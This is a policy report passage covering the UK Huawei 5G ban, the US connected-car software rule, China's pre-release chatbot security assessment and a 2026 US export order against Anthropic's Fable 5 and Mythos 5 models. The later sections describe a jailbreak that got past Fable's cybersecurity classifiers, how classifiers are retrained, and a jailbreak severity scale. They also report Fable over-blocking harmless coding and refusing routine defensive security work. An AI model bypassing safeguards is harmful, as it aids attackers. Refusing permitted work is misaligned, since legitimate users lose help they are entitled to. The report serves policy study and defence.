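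The NCSC thought that Huawei had two lawful ways to keep supplying Britain. It could redesign its equipment to use other companies' standard chips, but this would be a major engineering task and the United States could easily block this option too. Or it could make chips without any American tools, which would normally take decades. Either way, the inspectors would face unfamiliar products built in a hurry by a company whose engineering they already distrusted. The rule also threatened to stop Huawei from sending equipment and code to Banbury, because the centre there belonged to a company on the Entity List. Huawei later moved the centre into a separate company.

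After months of American lobbying had failed, the chip rule led the British government to ban Huawei 5G equipment. On 14 July 2020 the government barred operators from buying the equipment after the end of the year and told them to remove what they had by the end of 2027 (*Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*, 2020).

The NCSC's advice explains the purchase ban better than it explains the removal. Its experts had concluded that removing Huawei's equipment from all fixed and mobile networks would be more dangerous than leaving it in place, especially if operators had to do it quickly. Many MPs wanted Huawei removed, and Oliver Dowden (2020), the digital secretary, told the House of Commons that he had listened to them. Ministers decided to require removal only from 5G networks, over seven years.

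### What the government expected it to cost

Dowden gave MPs an estimate for each decision.

| Decision | Added delay to 5G | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| 35% cap, January 2020 | 1 year | Up to £1 billion |
| Ban on new purchases, July 2020 | 1 year | Up to £500 million |
| Removal by 2027, July 2020 | Up to a year, implied by the total | Hundreds of millions of pounds |
| Total | 2 to 3 years | Up to £2 billion |

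By this estimate, the January compromise, which let Huawei stay, accounted for about half the cost and at least a third of the delay. Nobody outside government can check the figures, because Matt Warman (2020), a junior minister, refused to publish the modelling on the grounds that it contained commercially sensitive information. BT, the former state telephone company, had given MPs a more pessimistic forecast that month, saying that removing high-risk suppliers entirely would probably cause blackouts and cost billions, according to ISPA's *Political Monitor 10/07/2020* (2020).

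The only firm evidence on the outcome is that 5G arrived. By February 2026, 83% of British premises could get standalone 5G, which runs on its own core network instead of using a 4G one (Lloyd, 2026, *Minister Lloyd speech at techUK Future Telecoms Conference 2026*). This figure does not show how much sooner 5G would have arrived with Huawei equipment.

### What happened to the timetable

The UK government announced the ban before it had the power to impose one. Parliament passed the Telecommunications (Security) Act in 2021, and on 13 October 2022 ministers sent legally binding directions to 35 operators. Each direction contained 12 requirements, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, monitors compliance, according to its *Monitoring direction under s.105Z12 of the Communications Act 2003*.

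Fierce Network's *UK extends deadline to remove Huawei 5G core gear* reported that BT had blamed Covid lockdowns for delays and warned that rushing the work could cut off customers. The UK government moved the interim deadline for clearing Huawei equipment out of the network core from 28 January 2023 to the end of that year. BT missed the new deadline for a small part of its older 2G and 3G service. The 2027 deadline for 5G did not change, according to Osborne Clarke's *Telecoms* (2022).

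Operators had seven years, so they could combine removal with upgrades they needed anyway. BT chose Sweden's Ericsson as a replacement in 2020. Virgin Media O2 signed contracts worth hundreds of millions of pounds with Ericsson and Finland's Nokia to upgrade most of its masts, according to Computer Weekly's *Virgin Media O2 accelerates UK 5G upgrade programme*.

### Paying for removal in the United States

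America's biggest mobile companies had mostly avoided Huawei, so the carriers that had to remove Chinese equipment were largely small rural ones that had bought it because it was cheap. Congress passed a law in March 2020 to remove it from their networks and later provided $1.9 billion to reimburse them. The carriers asked for about $5.6 billion, of which the FCC accepted roughly $5 billion as reasonable. The funding covered only about 40% of most carriers' approved costs.

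Many carriers said they could not finish without the rest of the money. The law gave each of them a year from its first payment to complete the work, but the FCC had to extend the deadline repeatedly. Congress authorised the missing $3.08 billion in December 2024, nearly five years after it had passed the law. The British government left the cost to the operators, which were large companies and had more time to spread it over.

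### Europe's uneven response

The European Union agreed on common advice about high-risk 5G suppliers in January 2020 but left each country to decide what to do. Sweden banned Huawei from new 5G networks that October. In 2024, Germany gave its operators until the end of 2026 to remove Chinese equipment from their core networks, and until the end of 2029 to replace critical management software in their access networks.

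In 2026 the European Commission was trying to require telecom operators to remove equipment from high-risk suppliers, chiefly Huawei and its Chinese rival ZTE. A revised Cybersecurity Act, still before the EU's lawmakers in July, would give operators three years to do so. Germany and Spain opposed the plan in late May, according to Mediasat's *Відмова від Huawei обійдеться операторам ЄС утричі дорожче, ніж рахував Брюссель* (2026).

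The argument is mostly about the cost of removal. GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile operators' association, estimated in July that it would be €30–40 billion, in a study that Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone, Orange and four other groups had commissioned. The Commission's estimate was €10–13 billion. Much of the gap exists because the Commission counted only mobile networks. GSMA Intelligence's figure for mobile networks alone was €16–22 billion, about 1.6 times the Commission's estimate instead of three times.

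Even that comparison probably favours the operators. Hosuk Lee-Makiyama, who directs the think tank ECIPE, objected that GSMA had counted the whole cost of new equipment, including equipment the operators would have replaced anyway. If an operator already planned to upgrade a mast in 2028, a law requiring it to replace the Chinese parts that year adds little cost.

Strand Consult, a consultancy and persistent critic of the operators, says that about 70 EU 5G networks already use only trusted suppliers. It puts more than 55% of the remaining problem in Germany, Italy and Spain, as reported in Telepolis.pl's *Miliardy na wymianę chińskiego sprzętu. Operatorzy i analitycy spierają się o koszty*. It also says that removal in Britain and Denmark went smoothly and cost far less than the operators had forecast. There is some reason to be sceptical of both sides' forecasts, because in 2019 GSMA put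 the cost of replacing Chinese equipment in Europe at €55 billion and Strand Consult put it at about $3.5 billion.

### Banning Chinese car software before it spreads

European governments are now arguing over equipment that operators installed years ago, a problem the United States tried to avoid with cars. A modern car contains a mobile modem, cameras, microphones and satellite positioning, and its maker can change the software remotely. American officials feared that companies answerable to the Chinese or Russian government could use these systems to collect data or interfere with the car.

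In January 2025, under its power to restrict technology from foreign adversaries, the Commerce Department banned certain Chinese connected-car hardware and software from new passenger vehicles. Chinese car brands had almost no American customers at the time. The rule took effect in March 2025, but its prohibitions begin with later model years.

| What the rule bans | Starting point |
|---|---|
| Chinese or Russian software for connectivity or automated driving | Model year 2027 |
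| Connected cars from makers under Chinese or Russian control, even if built in America | Model year 2027 |
| Chinese or Russian connectivity hardware | Model year 2030, or 1 January 2029 for parts without a model year |

The American rule bans software based on who wrote it, whereas the British inspectors had checked whether Huawei's code was safe. The American government therefore doesn't have to read millions of lines of code, but carmakers must trace software through several layers of suppliers, some of which refuse to show them the source code. Chinese software may stay if a non-Chinese company took it over before 17 March 2026. Jacobs's *US bans Chinese software from connected cars, triggering a major industry overhaul* describes how Chinese suppliers rushed to sell or spin off parts of their business. Eagle Wireless, a start-up in Ohio, bought code from Quectel, the Chinese company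 that leads the world in the modules that connect cars to mobile networks.

The same code therefore became legal when its owner changed. This makes some sense if the main danger is future updates, because the new owner controls them, but it does nothing about flaws already in the software.

The ban reached a few cars that Americans were already buying. Polestar, an electric car brand owned by the Chinese company Geely, cannot sell its 2027 models in the United States, but Volvo, which Geely also owns, has not faced a similar ban. Power Progress' *Off-highway machines could fall foul of Connected Vehicle Rule* (2026) infers that officials care more about how each brand develops its software than about who owns it. In June, AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026) reported that Ford had asked the Commerce Department for permission to keep importing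 its Lincoln Nautilus, which it builds in China. Other carmakers also applied, so in practice the rule also works as a licensing system.

Congress may tighten the US restrictions on connected cars. A proposed law would add ownership thresholds that could affect carmakers based outside China, according to *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties* (Yu, 2026). A Senate defence bill would keep the banned vehicles off military sites after 1 July 2027, and other vehicles with links to foreign adversaries from 2029. Mondaq's *Connected Vehicles Face Growing National Security Scrutiny Under Defense Bill* notes that Congress dropped a similar clause the year before.

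### Why the bans held

These bans control buyers inside the country, so they do not depend on cooperation abroad. A Chinese laboratory can get around export controls by renting American chips in Malaysia, but the British regulator would find out if an operator put up Huawei masts in Birmingham. There were also few buyers to watch, since the British directions went to only 35 companies, and the mobile operators among them need government licences to use the airwaves. Cars have millions of buyers, but the American rule binds the far fewer companies that make or import them.

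The British decisions on fibre broadband depended heavily on which other suppliers were available. The American chip rule harmed both Huawei's fibre equipment and its 5G equipment, and the NCSC distrusted both. Ericsson and Nokia could replace Huawei on mobile masts, but only Nokia could supply fibre equipment on the necessary scale. The NCSC judged that relying on a single company would be riskier than keeping Huawei, so operators could keep buying Huawei's fibre equipment for a transitional period. The 2022 directions still allowed Huawei up to 35% of the full-fibre access network, but banned new equipment affected by the American sanctions.

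Excluding a supplier can still make the technology more expensive. GSMA expects mobile equipment prices in Europe to rise by 24% if the Chinese companies leave, or by 42% if all their business goes to the largest remaining supplier. Those figures come from the operators' own study, which assumes that no newcomer takes the business. Even if they are right, operators could still buy 5G equipment at the higher prices. Similarly, American drivers can still buy connected cars, and the Pentagon kept using AI after it excluded Anthropic.

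## China's security assessment of chatbots before release

Since August 2023, companies have had to test a chatbot and get the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, to accept the results before offering it to the Chinese public. The rules depend mainly on the answers the chatbot gives, whereas bans on Huawei equipment and Chinese car software depend on who made the product. The requirement has no end date, and it is compulsory, unlike the American review of new models that began in June 2026.

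### Who has to file

The CAC and six other central regulators issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. They cover anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including companies that sell access to a model for other firms to build on. They exempt research, development and internal use, so a bank can give its staff a chatbot without asking the CAC. An earlier draft would have covered research and development.

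The security assessment applies to services offered to the public that have "public opinion attributes" or the ability to mobilise society. The phrase is vague and in practice covers most public products. *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), a guide from a consultancy that helps foreign companies launch in China, lists translation tools, coding assistants and AI features in cars among the products the assessment may cover.

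The company first assesses its own service or hires an outside assessor. If it does the assessment itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for the assessment and for its legal part must sign the report. The company then files through the cyberspace office of its province, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) in Beijing makes the final decision. After approval, the CAC publishes the service's name, and the company must show users the model's name and filing number.

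Officially this is a filing rather than a licence. Under the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which the Measures borrow, a company files within ten working days after launch, but officials examine chatbots before launch. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that officials had come to its offices to audit the model. The company failed the first time without a clear explanation and passed the second, and the process took months.

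A company that builds on another company's approved model has an easier route, which the CAC calls registration. For example, a hospital that connects an assistant to an approved model registers with the local cyberspace office and normally avoids the review of how the developer trained the model, according to Sabio's *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* (2026). The hospital still needs its own safeguards.

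### The test

TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, set the pass marks, which the Measures do not contain, in a technical document called *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The document lists 31 risks. Eight concern politics and public order, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system or harming the country's image, and nine are forms of discrimination. The rest include copyright infringement, invasion of privacy and unreliable medical information.

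| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions that could produce risky content | 1,000, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses no more than 5% |
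| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% clean |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% clean |

Companies must also sample each source of training data before and after collecting it, and reject the source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". They need a list of at least 10,000 banned keywords and should update it every week.

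A chatbot that declined every question about politics would easily pass the test of questions it should refuse but fail the test of questions it should answer. The 300 questions in the second test have to cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", and a model that refuses 16 of them fails. Developers therefore have to train their models to discuss sensitive subjects in an acceptable way, which is harder than blocking them.

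The numerical requirements are less strict than they look, because the company writes its own questions, draws its own sample and can retrain the model until it passes. A chatbot that gives 100 unsafe answers out of 1,000 still meets the standard. How hard the review is in practice probably depends more on officials' own test questions.

A national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), replaced much of this document on 1 November 2025. Its official number marks it as recommended rather than mandatory, though its introduction says it supports filing and registration. The pass marks did not change. The 90% rule and the 5% limit on data sources stayed in the main text, but the refusal rates, the sampling rules and the sizes of the question banks and keyword list moved to an appendix "for reference".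 Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the standard.

The new standard added checks for backdoors, which are hidden ways to control a model, and rules for models that run on a phone or other device. Such a device must have a security module that screens the model's output against keyword lists and updates the lists when it is online. The main requirements dropped some clauses from the 2024 document, under which companies were to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in making malware or biological and chemical weapons. Companies were also to assess whether their chip supply was secure. The translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought it unclear whether China could enforce the stricter parts of the new text while its AI companies compete so fiercely.

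### The first launches and the count since

Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023, but for months it was open only to invited users and business customers. On 31 August, 16 days after the Measures took effect, Baidu opened it to the public. SenseTime, Baichuan and Zhipu (now Z.ai) opened theirs the same day.

When several rivals launch on the same day, they have probably been waiting for permission. The review delayed Baidu by at most five and a half months, and by less if Ernie Bot still needed work in the spring. ChatGPT had come out only in November 2022, so a delay of a few months was a large part of the time the technology had been public.

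The CAC has since approved services at a growing rate.

| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 64 | Not published |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 30 June 2025 | 439 | 233 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The last row comes from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The CAC approved about 20 services a month in 2024 and 66 a month in September and October 2026. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes that one company can file several services and many applications can share a model, so these figures don't count models or companies. It also reports that more than 700 million people in China, over half the population, were using generative AI by the end of June 2026. The figure was about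 250 million at the end of 2024.

These figures fit the view that, after the first summer, the review shaped what chatbots could say but did little to slow their spread. The rules on updates probably helped limit delays. The 2025 standard calls for companies to repeat their own safety assessment after an important update, but it does not call for a new approval. If the CAC applies it that way, a company can switch an approved chatbot to a better model without waiting. Chinese models still trailed American ones by some months in 2026, but the chip shortage is a better explanation for that than the review, because the Measures do not restrict training.

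The CAC publishes approvals but not refusals or waiting times, so outsiders cannot tell how many services it turned down or how many companies never applied. A start-up that did not apply because it could not afford months of preparation would not appear in the table.

Some companies launched AI products without filing them. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* describes a national campaign in 2025 whose first stage targeted unfiled models. In Shanghai, the regulator had 15 large platforms, including the social network Xiaohongshu, remove unfiled AI products, unauthorised tools for cloning faces and voices, and advertising for both. By June 2025, platforms there had taken down more than 2,700 AI agents that broke the rules.

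### Foreign services and Apple's two-year wait

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have never been open to the public in mainland China, and the security assessment is only one reason. China's internet filters also block many foreign sites, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer their chatbots there. There is no public record of the CAC refusing any of them. Some Chinese users reach them through software that disguises their location.

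Apple is the best-documented foreign applicant. Its Apple Intelligence tools reached American iPhones in October 2024. The Cyberspace Administration of China approved a Chinese version on 15 July 2026, almost 21 months later, according to The Straits Times' *Apple gets long-awaited approval for Alibaba-powered iPhone AI tools in China*. Apple had briefly switched the tools on for some Chinese users that March, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Finally Cleared to Launch in China* (2026).

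Apple Intelligence did not launch in mainland China immediately after approval. Developers there got a test version on 4 November, according to Global Times' *Apple rolls out beta update with Apple Intelligence for Chinese mainland market*. It was still in testing on 1 December, and IT之家's *苹果 iOS 27.3 开发者预览版 Beta 3 发布* gave the end of that month as the expected public release date. If that date holds, Chinese iPhone owners will have waited about 26 months longer than Americans, compared with five months longer for Europeans.

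The CAC was only partly responsible for the delay. Apple needed a Chinese partner, and reports that it had chosen Alibaba came out only in February 2025, so the review itself can account for at most about 17 months, from then until the approval. Apple also rebuilt its AI tools on Google's Gemini models while it waited, and relations between the US and Chinese governments were poor. But the rules were part of the reason Apple needed a partner, since the 2024 document directed companies that build on another firm's model to use one already on file.

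The approved product also differs from the one Americans have. Alibaba's Qwen model answers some requests in Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and in Apple's writing tools, as ChatGPT does in other countries. The Chinese version also lacks Siri AI, the newer assistant that Apple has kept off European iPhones. IT之家's *苹果 iPadOS / macOS 27.3 DP Beta 2 系统更新后* reports that Apple had to extend its filing before the tools could come to iPads and Macs in November, so an approval covers particular kinds of device. TechNode reported that code in an earlier test version mentioned a local company that would supply "the required security mechanism", which the phone would download and update automatically. This mechanism closely resembles the module in the 2025 standard.

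Huawei and Xiaomi were on the same July list as Apple, but Chinese phone makers had built AI into their phones well before then. The long wait mainly hurt Apple, because Chinese buyers who wanted built-in AI could choose another brand.

### Companions and agents

The rules on AI companions have had a more visible effect on what people can use. The CAC and four other departments issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They cover services that imitate a person to offer continuous emotional contact, but not customer service, work assistants or teaching tools. According to Hunton's *China’s First Regulatory Framework for Virtual Companions Soon to Take Effect* (2026), companies must tell users that they are talking to an AI, remind those who seem addicted, and get a guardian's consent for children under 14. People's Daily Online's *China regulates AI human-like interaction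 services to protect minors* (2026) adds that the services may not encourage self-harm or manipulate users' emotions to push them into irrational decisions.

A company must submit a safety assessment to the provincial regulator when it launches a companion chatbot or adds one to an existing product, and again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The ordinary filing system does not require another review when a service grows.

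The largest developers began switching off their AI characters before the rules took effect, the Russian newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported on 7 July. The CAC identified one of the 133 services that completed filing in September and October as a human-like companion. Other companions may have filed earlier as ordinary chatbots, so this is not a full count. Still, companies had withdrawn a product that people were already using, which the 2023 Measures had seldom led to.

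On 8 May 2026, the CAC and two other ministries published a policy on AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. The government has so far issued no detailed rules for them. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) describes the policy as the first time China had treated agents as something to govern in their own right. In high-risk fields such as healthcare and public safety, agents will face mandatory standards, filing and product recalls, while low-risk fields will regulate themselves, according to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*. Users must keep the final decision over what an agent does. The policy also aims for 70% adoption of agents across China's major industries by 2027, which gives officials a reason not to let their reviews slow adoption.

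## The US export order that took two Claude models offline, June 2026

China reviews chatbots before the public can use them, but in June 2026 the US government acted against an AI model that was already on sale. Anthropic had released the model in two versions on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both from foreign nationals, and the company switched them off for everyone. This was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

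### From release to recall and back

On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior officials about Fable 5. Amazon sells access to Claude through its cloud service, and its researchers had found a way to prompt the model that got past some of the model's cybersecurity safeguards. *A warning from Amazon* (Nolan, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative, though a source told Politico that the government had asked for the company's opinion.

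The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June as an is-informed letter, a private notice to a single company. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence for exports of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties and set no end date, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report.

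Americans could still legally use both models, but Anthropic shut them out too because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The order covered foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. An internet address may show that a user is in Chicago, but not that she is a German on a work visa.

Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend and talked to officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies were on the list, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the order, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

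| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The public | A small group of Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US organisations |
| From 1 July | The public, with a stricter safeguard | The approved US organisations, while Anthropic sought to add others |

Mythos 5 remained restricted after the order ended. In the second half of July, Anthropic was offering it only to approved American institutions, according to the National Law Review, and was still working with the government on access for its foreign partners.

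### The legal basis

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Dawn, 2026). The second, the military-intelligence end-use rule, lets the department require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick wrote that officials feared this would happen to Fable and Mythos. He did not explain what those services would use the models for, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out.

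The department's letters to chip companies usually concern particular buyers, but this one applied a rule about Chinese and Russian intelligence services to a hospital in Britain. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes the letter's breadth as unprecedented.

Lawyers also doubted that an AI model was something the department could control in this way. Its rules cover goods, software and technology, and define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item. The law firm Mayer Brown noted on Mondaq that Lutnick had not identified any item that people needed Fable or Mythos to make. Even the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 had covered only model weights.

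The more serious objection was that nothing seemed to have been exported. Fable users send questions to Anthropic's servers and get answers back, but never receive the weights or source code. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security had told companies that using software in the cloud is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. All three were still on its website. The pending Remote Access Security Act also implied that the bureau lacked power over remote access.

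Under US law, a transfer of technology to a foreigner inside the United States is a deemed export only if the technology is "released". The bureau explained in a 2016 rule that potential access is not a release. The Harvard essay considers how the department might reply. The department's best argument rests on distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, which Anthropic had itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing. If enough answers can be used to reproduce much of the model, giving someone access amounts to handing over the technology slowly.

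In response, the essay compares a chatbot's answers to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code that people can read, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover object code. The essay argues that if the chance of laborious reverse engineering does not make object code a release, the chance of distillation should not make a chatbot's answers one. This is a persuasive reading of the rule, but it is less reassuring as policy, given the large-scale distillation that American agencies alleged in September.

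Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, suggested another legal basis for export controls. A single answer might count as technology if it contained information needed to build a controlled item, and Anthropic clearly releases each answer to the user. But Lutnick had restricted the models themselves, and therefore their harmless answers too.

The department's case for restricting access was strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, because anyone who has the weights and the design has the whole working model. Yet Anthropic's foreign staff were among the first people Lutnick exempted.

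### How serious was the jailbreak?

Officials feared that the bypass would give Fable's users the abilities of Mythos, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). The fear was reasonable, since Fable is the same model as Mythos with filters added. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

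David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the fullest public account of the government's side. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Amodei refused, Sacks wrote, so the administration reluctantly imposed the control. Semafor reported that officials also suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the technique, but it could not find out what evidence they had. Anthropic said nobody in the White House had raised this with the company.

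Anthropic disputed both the danger and officials' handling of it. A person familiar with the company told Fortune that Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and no earlier notice of a national security threat. Another told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before release and approved the launch. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. The company said it had seen the technique reveal a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

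The two accounts of 12 June overlap more than they first appear to. Politico reported that in several calls that day Amodei argued the bypass was narrow, and that he resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily. So he probably had a chance to withdraw the model, but he had only hours to decide and no written evidence to check.

Over the next two weeks Anthropic reviewed Amazon's report and tried the same tasks on weaker models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. The company's first statement had not mentioned that in one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could write that code too, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

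Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake, but the outside evidence is consistent with its results. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company and arguing that widely available models had similar abilities, according to Keeping Pace News' *Lessons Being Learned with Fable*. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* called it an "oddity" that the capabilities in Amazon's report were, by all accounts, not cutting-edge. The government has published nothing that contradicts this.

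CyberScoop also reported that the finding convinced officials that worse jailbreaks were about to follow. Anthropic's tests do not rule that out, because they show only that this technique unlocked very little. Before the launch, testers from the US and British governments and private firms had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, but Anthropic expected that somebody would eventually find one.

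Anthropic argued that the government's standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if officials applied it to everyone, since no developer can rule out jailbreaks. An administration official told Axios that the government did not see the same risk in other models on the market, because none exceeded the level Mythos had reached. If so, the standard would have stopped only new models as strong as Mythos, though it would still have been a severe rule for the companies building them.

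### The new safeguard and Anthropic's promises

Fable's filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests or answers that look dangerous. Anthropic trained a new one to block Amazon's technique, and it does so more than 99% of the time. Fable notifies the user of the blocked request and passes it to Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that CAISI, which tests AI for the Commerce Department, tried both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

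The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests. This is partly deliberate, because Anthropic leaves what it calls a safety margin, blocking requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. When attackers are rare, this can block many more harmless requests than dangerous ones. If, hypothetically, 10 of every 10,000 coding requests came from attackers, a classifier that stopped all ten but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would also block about 100 harmless requests. Some security professionals had already complained that Fable refused routine defensive work.

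Anthropic made four commitments to the government when the order ended:

- It will give officials early access to any model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, and to its safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
- It will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
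- It will set up teams for joint research with the government and provide computing power for government tests.
- It will work with the government and other companies towards a shared, voluntary standard for testing frontier models.

Little of this concerns the jailbreak that started the dispute. The government got promises about future models in return for lifting a restriction on current ones. Lutnick wrote in his letter of 30 June that the department could bring the restrictions back if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The commitments are formally voluntary, but a company that has just lost its best product for 18 days would probably not risk breaking them.

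### A scale for jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic therefore drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

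Assessors score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn it into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could learn the technique. They then add up the scores. A jailbreak that takes attackers no further than existing tools is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Assessors can raise the final level if they think the sum understates the danger, but they can't lower it.

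Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a software flaw from December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, now that every security scanner detects the flaw.

By this measure Amazon's finding would probably have been CJS-0, since weaker models could do the same things. Anthropic had already made that argument when it wrote the scale, so the result is unsurprising. Measuring harm against what attackers already have is still sensible, and exporters argue similarly when they claim foreign availability. But every strong model released without safeguards lowers the scores of jailbreaks found in other models. If a Chinese company publishes an open-weight model as good at hacking as Mythos, even a complete failure of Fable's safeguards will be rated as minor.

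Anthropic also invited outside researchers to report jailbreaks. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes the programme as unusually open, because researchers need not sign a confidentiality agreement and may report the same technique to other companies. But the programme does not pay researchers and covers only cybersecurity.

### Congress and the courts

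*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026) contains twelve questions that four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick on 18 June. The members asked whether other models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when access could be restored. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act sets out for emerging technologies.

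Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, partly answered the representatives' question at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that there had been no interagency review and that Kessler said none was required. Unlike an ordinary licence application, an is-informed letter does not need other departments' approval. But Lutnick had also relied on the act's power over emerging technologies, so this does not settle the question.

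Kessler denied that the order was "based on a phone call" from Amazon. He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and pointed to CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. His account seems at odds with CAISI's favourable view of Fable's original safeguards, but Anthropic is the only source for that view, and CAISI may have formed it after the order.

Some critics suspected that the order reflected a grudge against Anthropic, which the Pentagon had excluded as a supply chain risk three months earlier. Sacks denied that the two decisions were connected. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, wrote that he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". The capability argument is a non-political explanation for singling out Anthropic, but the government never published the threshold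 it had in mind.

A more lasting criticism was that nobody could predict when the government would do this again. Rozenshtein argued that the United States had shown it had a kill switch for frontier AI but no doctrine for using it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). He noted that Amodei had said days earlier that the government should have this power, with guardrails against arbitrary use. Anthropic therefore objected to the process rather than the power itself. Mayer Brown suggested that the bureau could publish technical thresholds in a temporary category on its control list, so developers would know in advance whether a model was likely to cause concern.

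Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under George W. Bush, pointed out that the same bureau was letting powerful AI chips go to China in exchange for a share of the revenue. In August a group of senators accepted that the security concerns might be real but warned of the harm when decisions are "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable", according to the Office of Senator Warner (2026). They gave the administration 30 days to explain its standards and legal authority. Swift (2026) reported in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* that Kessler had told the House the restrictions were a step towards government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models.

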